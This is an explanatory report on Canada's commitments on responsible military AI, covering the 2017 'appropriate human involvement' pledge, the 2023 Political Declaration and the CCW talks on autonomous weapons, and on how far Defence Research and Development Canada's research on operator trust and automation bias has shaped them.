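# Canada's positions on responsible military AI and the part played by Defence Research and Development Canada

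## Who sets Canada's position on military AI, and what DRDC contributes

Canada has made three kinds of public commitment about the military use of artificial intelligence (AI). The government promised in its 2017 defence policy to keep "appropriate human involvement" in the use of lethal force. It has since endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a statement of good practice that the United States launched in 2023. It has also endorsed documents from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026. Defence Research and Development Canada (DRDC), the defence department's science agency, studies many of the questions these texts raise, such as how far an operator should trust a machine. It is harder to establish whether DRDC scientists helped write the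 texts.

All three commitments are political rather than treaties, so a state that abandons one does not break international law by doing so. It does face diplomatic consequences, because allies trust it less and critics can quote its own words against it. Canadian forces are still bound by international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, which governs how armed forces fight, with or without AI, and requires them to direct their attacks at military targets. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires a legal weapons review, in which a state checks that it can use a new weapon lawfully.

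Most of the diplomatic argument concerns autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once somebody has activated them. States discuss these weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) and have not agreed on a definition. Canadian officials use the narrower phrase "fully autonomous" for a weapon that leaves no room for appropriate human involvement. A decision-support system is software that only proposes or ranks options, such as targets, for a person to decide on. A system with a human "in the loop" cannot carry out an action until a person approves it, whereas one with a human "on the loop" can act while a person watches and can step in. Both arrangements provide little human control if the person accepts the machine's output without enough checking. This tendency is called automation bias, and much of DRDC's research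 bears on it.

### Who does what

Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, negotiates for the country on arms control. The Department of National Defence and the Canadian Armed Forces (together, DND/CAF) are responsible for defence policy, including the 2017 promise. That policy gives negotiators little to work from. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian disarmament group, pointed out in *More clarity on Canada's views on military applications of artificial intelligence needed* that the policy mentions autonomous weapons only once.

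DRDC is the department's science branch. In *When the Teeth Eat the Tail* (2023), a study of Canadian defence AI, the historian Robert Engen describes its job as giving leadership and advice on defence science and technology, working with outside partners, and keeping the department's science investments coherent. Its head is an assistant deputy minister who answers to both the civilian deputy minister and the Chief of the Defence Staff. A different assistant deputy minister handles defence policy. Engen's main complaint about DND/CAF is that its branches work in isolation, each with its own plans and data, and seldom talk to each other. The separation between science and policy therefore matters more in Canada than it might elsewhere, because good DRDC research does not automatically reach the policy staff.

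The policy staff also bought advice on responsible AI without going through DRDC. Their office runs a programme called Mobilizing Insights in Defence and Security, which pays academics to brief the department. From 2019 it funded a network at Concordia University in Montreal that wrote briefing notes on accountability, regulation and the ethics of defence AI, including one on why the military needs specialised AI inspectors. The notes stopped in November 2021, and Engen presumes that the grant had run out.

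DRDC's own funding programme, Innovation for Defence Excellence and Security (IDEaS), is much larger, at 85 million Canadian dollars a year over 20 years, but it pays companies and universities to build things. By DRDC's count, 65 to 70 per cent of the proposals it receives involve AI in some way.

### How the AI Strategy divides the work

The DND/CAF Artificial Intelligence Strategy (Department of National Defence, 2024) sets out who would handle AI within defence and aims for an "AI-enabled" organisation by 2030. The main new body is a DND/CAF AI Centre, modelled on those that the United States and Australia set up in 2018 and Britain in 2022. The Centre is to lead the writing of ethics principles, operating practices and a risk framework that would cover a system from design to retirement. The framework would match transparency and human involvement to the risk, and the Strategy separately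 requires a human in the loop wherever lethal force is concerned.

The Strategy gives DRDC a modest part. It lists DRDC's research centres, along with the military's warfare centres and IDEaS, among the bodies the AI Centre would work with to set priorities, keep systems compatible and scale up what succeeds. The chapter on ethics names other in-house experts: the Defence Ethics Programme, which trains staff in ethical conduct, and the directorate for gender equality and intersectional analysis. It adds "and others", which could include DRDC, but the Strategy does not state that DRDC shapes Canada's rules on military AI.

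In 2024, the department promised the ethics principles and the framework but gave no date for either. It left timelines to a later implementation directive.

It is also unclear how much authority the AI Centre will have over the branches. Engen, working from a 2022 draft of the Strategy, noted that the department planned to give the Centre expertise but no governing powers, and to have decisions about AI made at the "lowest appropriate level". He took this to mean that each branch would govern itself. The final text keeps the phrase but also instructs leaders to respect the adoption processes the Centre develops.

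In 2021, the department used two AI hiring services to help shortlist candidates for executive posts without completing the impact assessment that a federal directive requires for automated decisions. A spokesperson said the AI had not made the final decisions. Engen thought this excuse met neither the letter nor the spirit of the directive, which also covers systems that only assist a decision. He is right, and the same point applies to weapons, because software that draws up a shortlist has already done much of the choosing, even if a person makes the final decision.

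### The workshops of 2021 and 2022

The closest documented link between DRDC and Canadian AI policy is a series of online workshops held over the autumn of 2021 and the winter of 2022. DRDC's partnerships directorate initiated the workshops, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario, ran them. A DRDC grant paid for the work. The resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence for Defence and Security* (Araya, 2022), lists contributing to the DND/CAF AI strategy among the aims of the series.

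The sessions covered semi-autonomous systems, cybersecurity and "pan-domain" command and control, meaning the coordination of forces across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Participants came from DND/CAF, other parts of government and AI research institutions. They discussed the ethics of autonomous systems, data quality, bias and human-machine teaming, but most of Araya's recommendations concern capability. He wants Canada to redesign procurement, treat data as a strategic asset and tie industry and universities more closely to defence. He covers governance briefly, calling for domestic oversight bodies for military AI and active Canadian engagement in multilateral talks, and he considers treaties on lethal autonomous weapons timely.

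Araya also writes that Canada is "supporting the international ban" on such weapons, but gives no source. The report carries a notice that its opinions are the author's, so the sentence is weak evidence of what the government thought and no evidence of what DRDC advised. The 2017 policy promises to keep appropriate human involvement, which is not the same as supporting a ban.

According to Engen, the draft AI Strategy was complete by the middle of 2022 and then waited for signatures. Araya's report came out on 17 August of that year, so if the project influenced the draft, it probably did so through its discussions or through DRDC staff who had sat in on them. A DRDC employee, Alexandre Jouan, gave Engen his copy of the unpublished draft, and DRDC cleared Engen to cite it. This is weak evidence that DRDC had some connection to the drafting, and it doesn't show that DRDC wrote the draft.

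### What DRDC studies

Engen's annex lists 44 DRDC reports related to AI or automation from 2009 to 2022. Most cover engineering work. DRDC scientists and their contractors used machine learning to spot ships in satellite radar images and to classify objects on the seabed by sonar, and they spent years on automated defence of computer networks. A few titles are closer to the use of force: automatic target recognition for small autonomous vehicles, computing needs for the military's joint targeting section, and training that keeps operators attentive while they supervise automated systems, which is central to whether a human in the loop does any good.

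DRDC's closest work to a paper on responsible military AI is *Artificial Intelligence, Robotics, Ethics, and the Military* (Wasilow and Thorpe, 2019). According to Imre-Millei's *Canada's Drone Use and the Defence Ethics Program* (2025), Wasilow and Thorpe derived a twelve-point framework for judging new technology from the principles and values that the Defence Ethics Program teaches. The framework covers matters such as bias, reliability and accountability. They asked whether the technology might lower the barrier to starting a conflict, and what should happen when soldiers disagree with a machine's output. They also included a sample training scenario about a drone swarm.

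Imre-Millei's own research gives some evidence of whether anyone took this up. She interviewed 42 army and air force members who fly, maintain or oversee drones, and read the summaries of all 151 scenarios that the ethics programme had online in May 2025. Nine were relevant to problems a drone operator might face, but three of those were about alcohol, and none had been written with drones in mind. Many of her interviewees said that discussing the ethics of their equipment was new to them. She concluded that, as far as an outsider can tell, questions of the kind Wasilow and Thorpe raised have not entered the ethics programme or drone training. However, she could not review the course materials, and she was studying education, not diplomacy. Wasilow and Thorpe's paper was designed to fit an existing departmental programme, yet six years later she found no trace of it there. This is a reason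 for caution in assuming that DRDC research influences foreign policy, which is further removed from its work.

An older line of work seems to have been adopted more widely. Engen notes that the forces' most-used leadership framework of the past two decades is the Pigeau-McCann model, which treats automated control systems as feedback mechanisms that lack the properties of command. Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann developed it as defence scientists in Toronto, at what is now a DRDC laboratory. They argue that only a person can command, although a machine may control something. This idea is consistent with a policy of human involvement in lethal force, but that does not show that either led to the other.

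### A trust model for weapon crews

DRDC's Toronto centre specialises in human performance, and its best-known researcher on human-machine teaming is Ming Hou. Engen's list of contracts includes one from 2019, worth 6.38 million Canadian dollars, to support DRDC's research on human-autonomy interaction. In *IMPACTS*, Hou, Ho and Dunwoody (2021) set out a model of the qualities a machine needs before a person can reasonably trust it, then built a weapons aid to fit that model. Ho also works at DRDC, and Dunwoody is in the Royal Canadian Air Force.

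Hou and colleagues distinguish autonomy from ordinary automation. Any task has four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Older automation usually helps with one of these, at a low or moderate level, while an autonomous system can do all four at a high level. The more a machine takes over, the worse the consequences when it fails, which researchers call the lumberjack effect. Users can judge a simple tool almost entirely by its past performance. Hou and colleagues argue that to trust a system that makes its own choices, people need the same sort of grounds they have for trusting one another, including integrity as well as competence.

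The name IMPACTS is an acronym for the seven characteristics they ask for:

- **Intention:** the machine pursues the same goal as its operator, and the operator can see that it does.
- **Measurability:** people can measure how it performs.
- **Performance:** it behaves predictably and reliably.
- **Adaptivity:** it adjusts to the situation.
- **Communication:** information passes in both directions.
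- **Transparency:** it reveals enough of its workings for the operator to follow.
- **Security:** it withstands attack, including attempts to corrupt its data.

The team used the seven as design rules for a decision aid called the Authority Pathway for Weapon Engagement, which guides crews of uncrewed aircraft through the long, complicated and error-prone process of engaging a target. Subject-matter experts tried the aid in a large exercise in 2018 while controlling several uncrewed vehicles at once. Their feedback was positive, which Hou and colleagues took as a sign that the aid was effective and that the model is useful to designers.

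The second conclusion is easier to accept than the first. Favourable feedback shows that experienced people found the aid helpful and would probably use it, but feedback alone cannot show that they would notice when the aid was wrong. For a policy that depends on human judgment, how often operators catch bad recommendations matters more than how satisfied they are with the aid.

Hou (2024), in *Trust Management for Human-AI Symbiosis*, comes closer to addressing that problem. Hou aims for an appropriate level of trust, which may mean less trust, and proposes a mechanism that would continuously evaluate and recalibrate a person's trust in an AI system as they work together. This research could help a Canadian diplomat explain what human involvement means in practice, but Hou wrote it as advice for people who design and build systems.

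### Looking for direct input

DRDC's scientists work with allies through technical exchanges. Hou co-wrote the 2020 final report of an autonomy project under the Technical Cooperation Program, through which Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States share defence research. His design methods have also featured in a NATO lecture series on uncrewed aircraft. Engen's list also includes a 2021 report on AI for military decision-making that DRDC Valcartier, the agency's centre near Quebec City, produced with Dutch and Italian partners. Araya mentions that Canada contributed to NATO's 2021 AI strategy, which sets out principles such as lawfulness and accountability, but does not identify the officials or scientists involved.

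Direct evidence of DRDC's part in the three commitments is missing. Engen, Araya and the AI Strategy do not mention a DRDC scientist on a Canadian delegation to the CCW, or DRDC testimony to Parliament on autonomous weapons. Colleagues in the same department may well have shared advice without leaving a public record, and a full answer would require the delegation lists and committee transcripts.

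DRDC's *Impact Report 2025* (2025) is consistent with this. It describes several AI projects, including ARAMIS, a tool that screens video from aircraft, which DRDC demonstrated to allies at the Bold Quest exercise. Another tool, CADET, was used in an exercise to sort through more than 24,000 invented social media messages and picked out the disinformation narratives planted among them. DRDC also collected labelled radar data on small boats and drones to train AI, and tested radar-aimed machine guns against small drones, though the report does not describe the gunner's role. The report does not mention the Political Declaration, the Declaration's working group on accountability, the REAIM summits or Canada's 2025 submission to the UN. However, it is a short booklet of highlights, with entries on topics such as ice damage to a frigate and the sizing of body armour, and it would be unlikely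 to mention quiet advice to diplomats.

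## The 2017 promise of "appropriate human involvement" in lethal force

Canada's oldest commitment on military AI is a single sentence in a passage about drones. *A new Canadian approach to defence*, a chapter of the 2017 defence policy *Strong, Secure, Engaged*, commits the Canadian Armed Forces to "maintaining appropriate human involvement" whenever they use "military capabilities that can exert lethal force". Just before this, the government acknowledges that remotely piloted systems may become more autonomous and promises to support Canadian leadership in international talks on the subject. The list of new initiatives just after it begins with investment in drones, including an armed aircraft for surveillance and precision strikes. The government eventually ordered eleven MQ-9B drones in December 2023.

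A crew on the ground flies a drone of this kind and decides on each strike, so the promise did not restrict the purchase it accompanied. The promise applies to anything that can exert lethal force, not only drones, and it does not specify which decisions a person has to make or what would make that person's involvement "appropriate".

The Government of Canada's *Our North, Strong and Free* succeeded *Strong, Secure, Engaged* in 2024. The same year, the defence department's AI Strategy and a Canadian submission to the UN both repeated the phrase "appropriate human involvement".

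### What Canada counts as involvement

Canada explained the phrase most fully in its *Commentary by Canada on the operationalization of the Guiding Principles*. The principles are eleven statements about autonomous weapons that the CCW's group of governmental experts endorsed in 2019. The copy on the disarmament site Ceasefire.ca is undated, but officials probably wrote the commentary after December 2019, because one passage closely follows instructions that Canada's foreign minister received that month. The commentary's definition of involvement reappears almost word for word in Canada's official 2024 submission to the UN, which is good evidence that the copy is genuine.

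That definition describes involvement as "encompassing both human judgment and human control". Canada says people should exercise judgment in, for example, research, procurement, testing, legal review, training, the choice of targets, the release of the weapon and the review afterwards. People deploying a weapon should also weigh the surroundings, the mission, the type of target, the operators' training and how well they expect the system to perform.

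This list could mean that a person has to exercise judgment at every stage, including the choice of each target. It could also be read more loosely, as requiring enough human judgment over the weapon's whole life, so that a lot of it early on can make up for little at the moment of firing. The commentary gives some support to both readings. Canada objects that fully autonomous weapons would remove people from "part of their life cycle" and so make responsibility hard to trace, which favours the strict reading. But Canada also describes lethal autonomous weapons as "less than fully autonomous", and accepts that a high degree of autonomy might sometimes make the use of force more precise. These remarks favour the looser reading, since they would make little sense if Canada wanted a person to decide on every shot.

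Because of how Canada defines fully autonomous weapons, its statement that they are unacceptable is almost true by definition. Nobody can tell which weapons Canada has ruled out until someone establishes how much human involvement is appropriate.

### A ship's gun and a list of targets

Under the Department of National Defence's AI Strategy, applications involving lethal force "must always retain the human in the loop". A weapon could meet either this standard or the 2017 one and fail the other, even though the strategy's wording sounds like a firmer version of the 2017 promise.

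The Phalanx gun on Canada's Halifax-class frigates defends the ship against incoming missiles. In its automatic mode, it finds, tracks and fires at a missile without waiting for an order, because a sailor would not have time to study a screen and approve each burst. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last 1,500 metres in five seconds.

The gun is probably acceptable on the looser reading of the commentary. Engineers designed it for a narrow class of targets, the navy tested it, lawyers can review it, and a captain decides when to switch it to automatic. It fails on the strict reading because no person judges the particular target or shot. Canada presumably doesn't think guns like the one on its own frigates should be banned worldwide, so the looser reading is more plausibly what Canada means.

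That reading could also permit much more troubling weapons. Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a large area for several hours and attack whatever its software classifies as a tank. Designers, testers and lawyers worked on the drone too, and a commander launched it. It differs from the gun in its setting, because civilians may be driving around in the search area and the commander can't foresee what the drone will encounter. Canada's list of factors to weigh would cover this difference, but it doesn't indicate how much risk is too much.

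If "in the loop" means, as it usually does, that a person approves each action, the AI Strategy rules out the automatic gun. But an older gun that follows fixed rules may not count as AI, and shooting down an uncrewed missile may not count as lethal force. The first argument weakens if a navy adds machine learning to help the gun tell targets apart, and the second weakens if the incoming object might be a crewed aircraft. The department may also have used "in the loop" loosely, to mean only that people must stay in charge.

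If a decision-support system proposes 400 targets in a ten-hour shift, the officer who must approve them has 90 seconds for each. The system meets the in-the-loop rule, since no attack happens until the officer agrees. But 90 seconds is hardly enough to check where the information came from or who else is in the building, and automation bias makes a tired officer likely to accept the system's proposals. The older standard works better in this case. In its commentary, Canada wants technology to leave "adequate space for human risk assessment and decision-making", and 90 seconds per target leaves very little.

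The in-the-loop rule requires human approval without regard to its quality, which makes it too strict for the gun and too lenient for the software. A 2025 article in Policy Options, a Canadian public-policy magazine, proposes using the military's existing legal reviews of new weapons to define and quantify, before purchase, the human control each weapon needs. Canada could do this without waiting for a treaty. People would need enough time and information to halt an operation.

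This is the most practical suggestion in the Canadian debate, although the numbers would be hard to set. Ninety seconds may be plenty of time to review a strike on a missile launcher alone in a desert, but dangerously short for a strike on an apartment block. Extra time also doesn't help much if the officer has no independent information to check the recommendation against. DRDC's research on when operators trust machines would help anyone writing such a requirement.

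### The American standard

The closest foreign equivalent is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human in the loop, so an American weapon may select and attack targets by itself if people exercised enough judgment in designing, approving and deploying it.

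The directive deals with the ship's gun much more clearly than Canada's texts do. Under it, senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The 2023 version exempts systems that defend a crewed vessel or base against sudden or massed attack, as long as an operator supervises them and they don't select people as targets. Canada's published standard has no such exception, so Canadian officials have to justify the gun from general principles.

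Canada and the United States both use the word "appropriate", which leaves them a lot of freedom. Canada's addition of "control" could matter, because many states that want a treaty ask for human control, while the United States prefers to talk about judgment. The broad word "involvement" lets Canada agree with both sides. Canada's standard would be stronger than the American one if it required both judgment and control in every case, but "encompassing both" could equally mean that either is enough.

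### The ban that Canada was supposed to seek

For a while, the government appeared to have a more ambitious aim. On 13 December 2019, François-Philippe Champagne, the new foreign minister, received a mandate to "advance international efforts to ban" the development and use of fully autonomous weapons, according to *Canada's efforts on responsible AI must include ban on autonomous weapons*, by the disarmament group Project Ploughshares. The group found little sign that he acted on it. Canada did not speak during a week of CCW sessions in September 2020, and Champagne did not focus on the subject when explaining the country's foreign policy that year. The pandemic was at best a partial excuse, since Germany took a leading role in the same period.

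In its later article *No Canadian leadership on autonomous weapons*, Project Ploughshares concluded that the government never implemented the mandate. Canada had instead joined Australia, Britain, Japan, South Korea and the United States in proposing principles and good practices in March 2022. Project Ploughshares thought these looked voluntary, and that referring to good practices implied that the weapons were inevitable. A rival proposal with 23 supporters, among them Austria, Ireland and Switzerland, called for limits on certain types of weapon.

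In its commentary on the Guiding Principles, Canada writes that it is committed to advancing efforts towards a ban, but a few pages later it writes that "further discussion within the CCW is required before calling for a particular outcome". These statements are only narrowly compatible. Canada believes that fully autonomous weapons could not comply with humanitarian law, so it can favour a ban in principle without thinking that states urgently need a new treaty to achieve one. However, a minister instructed to advance a ban would normally be expected to call for an outcome at some point.

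By 2024 the government's wording no longer included the ban. In *Canada's views on Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the UN submission that repeats the definition of involvement, the government says it is "committed to advancing international discussions". It still opposes fully autonomous weapons and would support a principle prohibiting weapons that cannot be used lawfully. It lists a binding treaty as one option but says it is unclear what gaps in existing law a treaty would fill.

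### Three complaints about the policy

Project Ploughshares argued in *How Canada can get up to speed on the ban* that Canada needs to clarify what "appropriate human involvement" means. The group wanted the defence department and the armed forces to endorse the definition too, rather than leave it to diplomats. Branka Marijan, a researcher with the group, made a similar request to the House of Commons defence committee. According to the record on openparliament.ca, she asked for a full framework on AI and defence that would set out Canada's commitment to human control and legal accountability.

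Canada can reasonably reply that the law of armed conflict uses many flexible terms, such as the duty to take "feasible" precautions, because nobody can list every situation in advance, and that a legal review can apply a flexible standard to each weapon. But outsiders can't learn what the standard means from reviews they never see. Canada's 2024 submission also supports the critics, because it shows that Canada was still seeking help to define its main term seven years after making the promise. In it, Canada proposed that states should, as a next step, seek a common understanding of what "human involvement" the law requires and use it to decide where full autonomy begins.

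Craig Martin, a law professor, thinks the vagueness is deliberate. *Policy Brief on Canada's Position on Autonomous Weapons* (Martin, 2026) describes Canada's approach as "studied ambiguity": Canada speaks in favour of a ban and contributes seriously to the expert group, but avoids concrete support for new binding obligations and hasn't imposed meaningful constraints at home. Martin considers this posture understandable, but argues that by July 2026 the time for it had passed. The expert group had produced a "rolling text", a draft of possible prohibitions and regulations that its members kept revising. In September 2025, Brazil led 42 states in supporting negotiations based on this draft, and by March 2026 more than 70 states, over half the parties to the CCW, supported them. Martin urged Canada to join them and saw little conflict with its existing policy, because the rolling text closely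 matches what Canada has said about human control and humanitarian law.

This is a good answer to Canada's question about gaps. If the draft mostly repeats what Canada already believes the law requires, joining it would add little to Canada's obligations and would commit other states that read the law differently. A sceptic could ask why anyone needs a treaty that repeats existing law. In reply, Martin relies on the International Committee of the Red Cross and a growing number of lawyers, who doubt that weapons with little or no human supervision can always distinguish civilians from combatants, keep harm proportionate and take the required precautions. Because general rules leave each state to judge its own weapons, specific rules would make it easier to show that a weapon doesn't comply.

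Existing law looks strongest on who is responsible for a machine's mistakes. West, in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, approaches autonomous weapons through the law already in force, which assigns responsibility to states and to the people who command and operate weapons. In its 2024 submission, Canada likewise holds commanders accountable for every use of force under their command, whether by a human subordinate or a machine.

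That works well for the state, which has to answer for what its armed forces do, but less well for individuals, because a war crime usually requires intent or knowledge. If a weapon kills civilians in a way that no one could have predicted, a court may find nobody guilty. Stricter rules on testing and supervision would reduce this problem, and governments could adopt them with or without a treaty. West's argument weakens the claim that no law governs autonomous weapons, but it doesn't settle whether the law is specific enough.

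### Votes and talks, 2023 to 2026

Canada has been more willing to vote for discussion than to call for negotiations. In December 2023 it supported UN General Assembly resolution 78/241, which asked states for their views on autonomous weapons. Canada says 163 other states also supported it. Canada welcomed the resolution's description of the CCW expert group as the central forum, but thought the text could have gone further on algorithmic bias.

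A second resolution passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The United Nations press service named the three opponents as Belarus, North Korea and Russia, so Canada did not vote against it. The next resolution was more pointed, calling on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records the final vote on 1 December 2025 as 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. Given its vote in 2023, Canada is unlikely to have been one of the six opponents, though the totals don't prove how it voted.

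Canada's tone stayed cautious inside the CCW. Global Affairs Canada (2025) complained in October about procedural blockages in the convention. A month later, the Government of Canada's *Working paper* (2025) praised the expert group's "incremental progress" and asked for "meaningful human control where it is required" to uphold the principles of humanitarian law. "Meaningful human control" is the treaty supporters' favourite phrase, but Canada added the condition "where it is required" and did not ask for a treaty. Canada regretted that it could only submit the paper in writing instead of delivering it as a speech.

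The expert group finished its work on 4 September 2026, and its chair told a preparatory meeting that members had adopted the final report by consensus. According to a United Nations transcript, the official presiding at that meeting said the group had agreed on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", leaving open whether it would be binding. States then had to decide what to do with these elements at the CCW's review conference in Geneva, which opened on 16 November. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against.

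The CCW works by consensus, so a dozen opponents were more than enough to block agreement. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday, this had become a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. Overnight, the treaty's supporters offered an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts, and then one whose legal force states would settle later. Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions. At about half past three on Saturday morning, "negotiate" was changed to "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions was dropped. The talks will continue for two more years without a firm commitment to rules, according to the Associated Press' *Nations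 agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

Løvold blames Russia and the United States and does not mention Canada. The outcome suits Canada's stated position uncomfortably well, because Canada had asked for more discussion before anyone called for a particular result. It also undermines Canada's main reason for preferring the CCW, that the major military powers belong to it. Their membership would make an agreement valuable, but any one of them can block it.

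Løvold expects states that want binding rules to pursue them outside the CCW, as Canada did with anti-personnel mines. When CCW talks in 1996 produced only limited restrictions on the mines, Canada invited willing governments to work outside the convention, and they signed a complete ban in Ottawa the following year without the United States, Russia or China. Canada has shown no sign of doing the same for autonomous weapons, and its November 2025 paper closed by affirming its "unwavering commitment" to the CCW.

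## The 2023 Political Declaration and Canada's work on accountability

Canada's second commitment is to the Political Declaration that the US State Department issued on 16 February 2023, at the first REAIM summit in The Hague. The February text set out twelve practices for states to follow when they develop or use military AI. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law, it turned existing Pentagon and NATO principles into something other countries could sign. As of September, the United States had not announced any endorsements.

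Countries endorsed the Declaration after the State Department revised the text. The White House fact sheet *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), dated 1 November, lists 31 countries that had joined, including Canada. Canada had therefore endorsed the Declaration by that date, but the fact sheet does not give the day each country joined. Leah West's 2024 paper dates the first 32 endorsements to the February summit, but 32 is the November figure with the United States included. AGORA's archive copy of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) dates the revised text to 9 November, so these governments probably agreed to it before Washington published it. A few days later, the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) listed 45 endorsing states besides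 the United States, again including Canada.

### What changed between February and November

The revisions were meant to attract more signatures, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. The largest cut was a clause on keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had already made that promise together in 2022, but some other states thought that endorsing the clause would lend legitimacy to nuclear weapons.

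Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces the February list, so readers can also see the smaller edits.

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Humans control all actions critical to decisions on their use | No mention |
| Care by personnel | "Appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Appropriate care" |
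| Senior oversight | Covers "all" high-consequence AI | The word "all" is gone |
| Principles | States adopt, publish and implement them | States adopt and implement them, and release "appropriate information" on how |
| Switching a system off | States must build in this ability | One example of a suitable safeguard |
| Exports | States discuss how the practices apply to AI they sell | No mention |
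| Automation bias | No mention | Training should reduce it |

The removal of "human judgment" matters most for Canada, because its own policy centres on human involvement. West finds it unsurprising that a text meant to win consensus avoids both "human judgment" and "human control", since states have long argued over the two terms. But the February version included "human judgment", so its removal was deliberate.

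The change to the off-switch requirement is easier to defend. Requiring an off switch in every system makes little sense for software that sorts invoices, though it makes good sense for a weapon. The November text is also better in places. Unlike the February version, it mentions automation bias and encourages states to use AI to protect civilians.

### The ten measures

Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published an official copy of the November text, *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which has ten measures and six commitments. Steene and Jenks (2023) explain it measure by measure in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Steene, a Pentagon official, helped develop the Declaration, and Jenks advised the US Army on the law of war. They stress that "military AI capabilities"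 includes payroll, recruitment and intelligence software as well as weapons, which helps explain why the wording is so general.

The Declaration calls on endorsing states to have their armed forces adopt its principles and to take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep their use of AI lawful. It also says senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI where failure would have serious consequences. Steene and Jenks point out that this measure does not cover use. For example, a general would have to approve a system before it is fielded, but not what an operator does with it.

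States should also minimise "unintended" bias. The qualifier allows for ordinary cases of deliberate bias. Steene and Jenks have in mind an army that may want its promotion software to favour people with language skills, or people in a branch that is short of officers. They chose "minimise" over "eliminate" because nobody can remove every bias.

Three measures concern people. Personnel should exercise appropriate care. The state's own defence staff should be able to audit the methods, data and documents behind a system, but outsiders gain no right to do so. Anyone who uses a system or approves its use should have enough training to understand its limits and resist automation bias.

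The remaining measures concern engineering and depend on each other. A system should have an explicit, well-defined use, because otherwise testers do not know what to test. If engineers build and test a program to recognise tanks in open desert, good results are weak evidence of how it would perform in a city. Testing should continue throughout the system's life, and if the system keeps learning after delivery, somebody has to monitor whether its safety features still work. States should add safeguards in proportion to the harm a failure could do, such as a way to detect unintended behaviour and shut the system down.

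The Declaration does not ban any weapon or require a human in the loop, and it has no inspections or other means of verification. Each government decides what information about its own conduct is "appropriate" to release. A state could endorse all ten measures and still field a weapon that chooses its own targets, if it had tested the weapon, reviewed its legality and trained the crew. Canada's AI Strategy would not allow that if "in the loop" has its usual meaning. Endorsing the Declaration does not loosen Canada's own rule or help Canada hold an ally to it.

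### Canada and Portugal's working group

The endorsing states first met in March 2024, when the Declaration had 54 endorsers. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) counts 161 participants from 60 countries over two days. According to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push*, 46 of the governments present had endorsed the Declaration and 14 came as observers. They set up three working groups, which had about a year before a second conference in 2025.

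The United States and Bahrain led the group on assurance, which covered defined uses, testing and safeguards. Austria led the group on oversight, which covered legal reviews, senior officials and bias. Canada and Portugal led the group on accountability, which covered the three measures on care, auditable documentation and training. Most of the accountability work concerns what people should know and do before a disaster, rather than whom to punish afterward.

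The work suited DRDC's researchers on trust in machines, since Canada was now jointly responsible for advice on training people to guard against automation bias. There is no public evidence that DRDC took part. Breaking Defense interviewed two American officials and did not name anyone from the Canadian delegation. One of the officials, Mallory Stewart of the State Department, saw governments' ability to talk to each other in private as a strength.

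The group's results are equally obscure. UN Web TV's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* advertises an October 2024 UN side event on how the endorsers were "putting principles into action". Palayer and Bruun, reviewing that year, describe the groups' tasks but report no guidelines or other product. Canada and Portugal do not appear to have published any. *Canada's Views on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, which the Government of Canada sent to the UN in 2025, mentions neither the group nor the Declaration, although accountability is one of its themes. If the group had finished a product, Canada would have had good reason to mention it there. The group may still have held useful private exchanges, with or without DRDC.

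Staffing may be part of the explanation. According to openparliament.ca, Branka Marijan of Project Ploughshares told MPs that Canada had sat on the sidelines of the debate on autonomous weapons, and she pointed to limited resources at Global Affairs Canada and the defence department.

### What "appropriate care" asks of a commander

One public document, West's September 2024 paper, was written to support Canada's leadership of the group. West is a law professor who served ten years in the army, and the defence department's Mobilizing Insights in Defence and Security programme paid for part of the work. She advises the group in the paper but does not record what its members agreed or mention DRDC.

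"Appropriate care" is not a term of humanitarian or criminal law, though the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also uses it. West takes it to mean that commanders and operators make conscious decisions about an AI system in a particular setting. They should draw on what they know about the system, their training, the target and its surroundings, and the law.

Suppose a decision-support system recommends striking a warehouse on the edge of a town, having classified it as an ammunition store. On West's account, the commander needs to know five things before relying on that recommendation:

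1. How many people and buildings nearby might be civilian? Here the answer is probably a lot, whereas in a naval battle it might be none.
2. How well does the system tell military objects from civilian ones?
3. How recent are its data, and how does it weigh new information against old? The warehouse may have held shells in March and displaced families in May.
4. Does it lean towards leaving a target alone when the evidence is ambiguous? The law presumes that a doubtful building is civilian.
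5. Can its operators set it to hold back from certain lawful targets, such as a school that the enemy is using, if the rules of engagement require that?

West notes that the law of distinction does not strictly require the last two, but they help a commander predict what the system will do.

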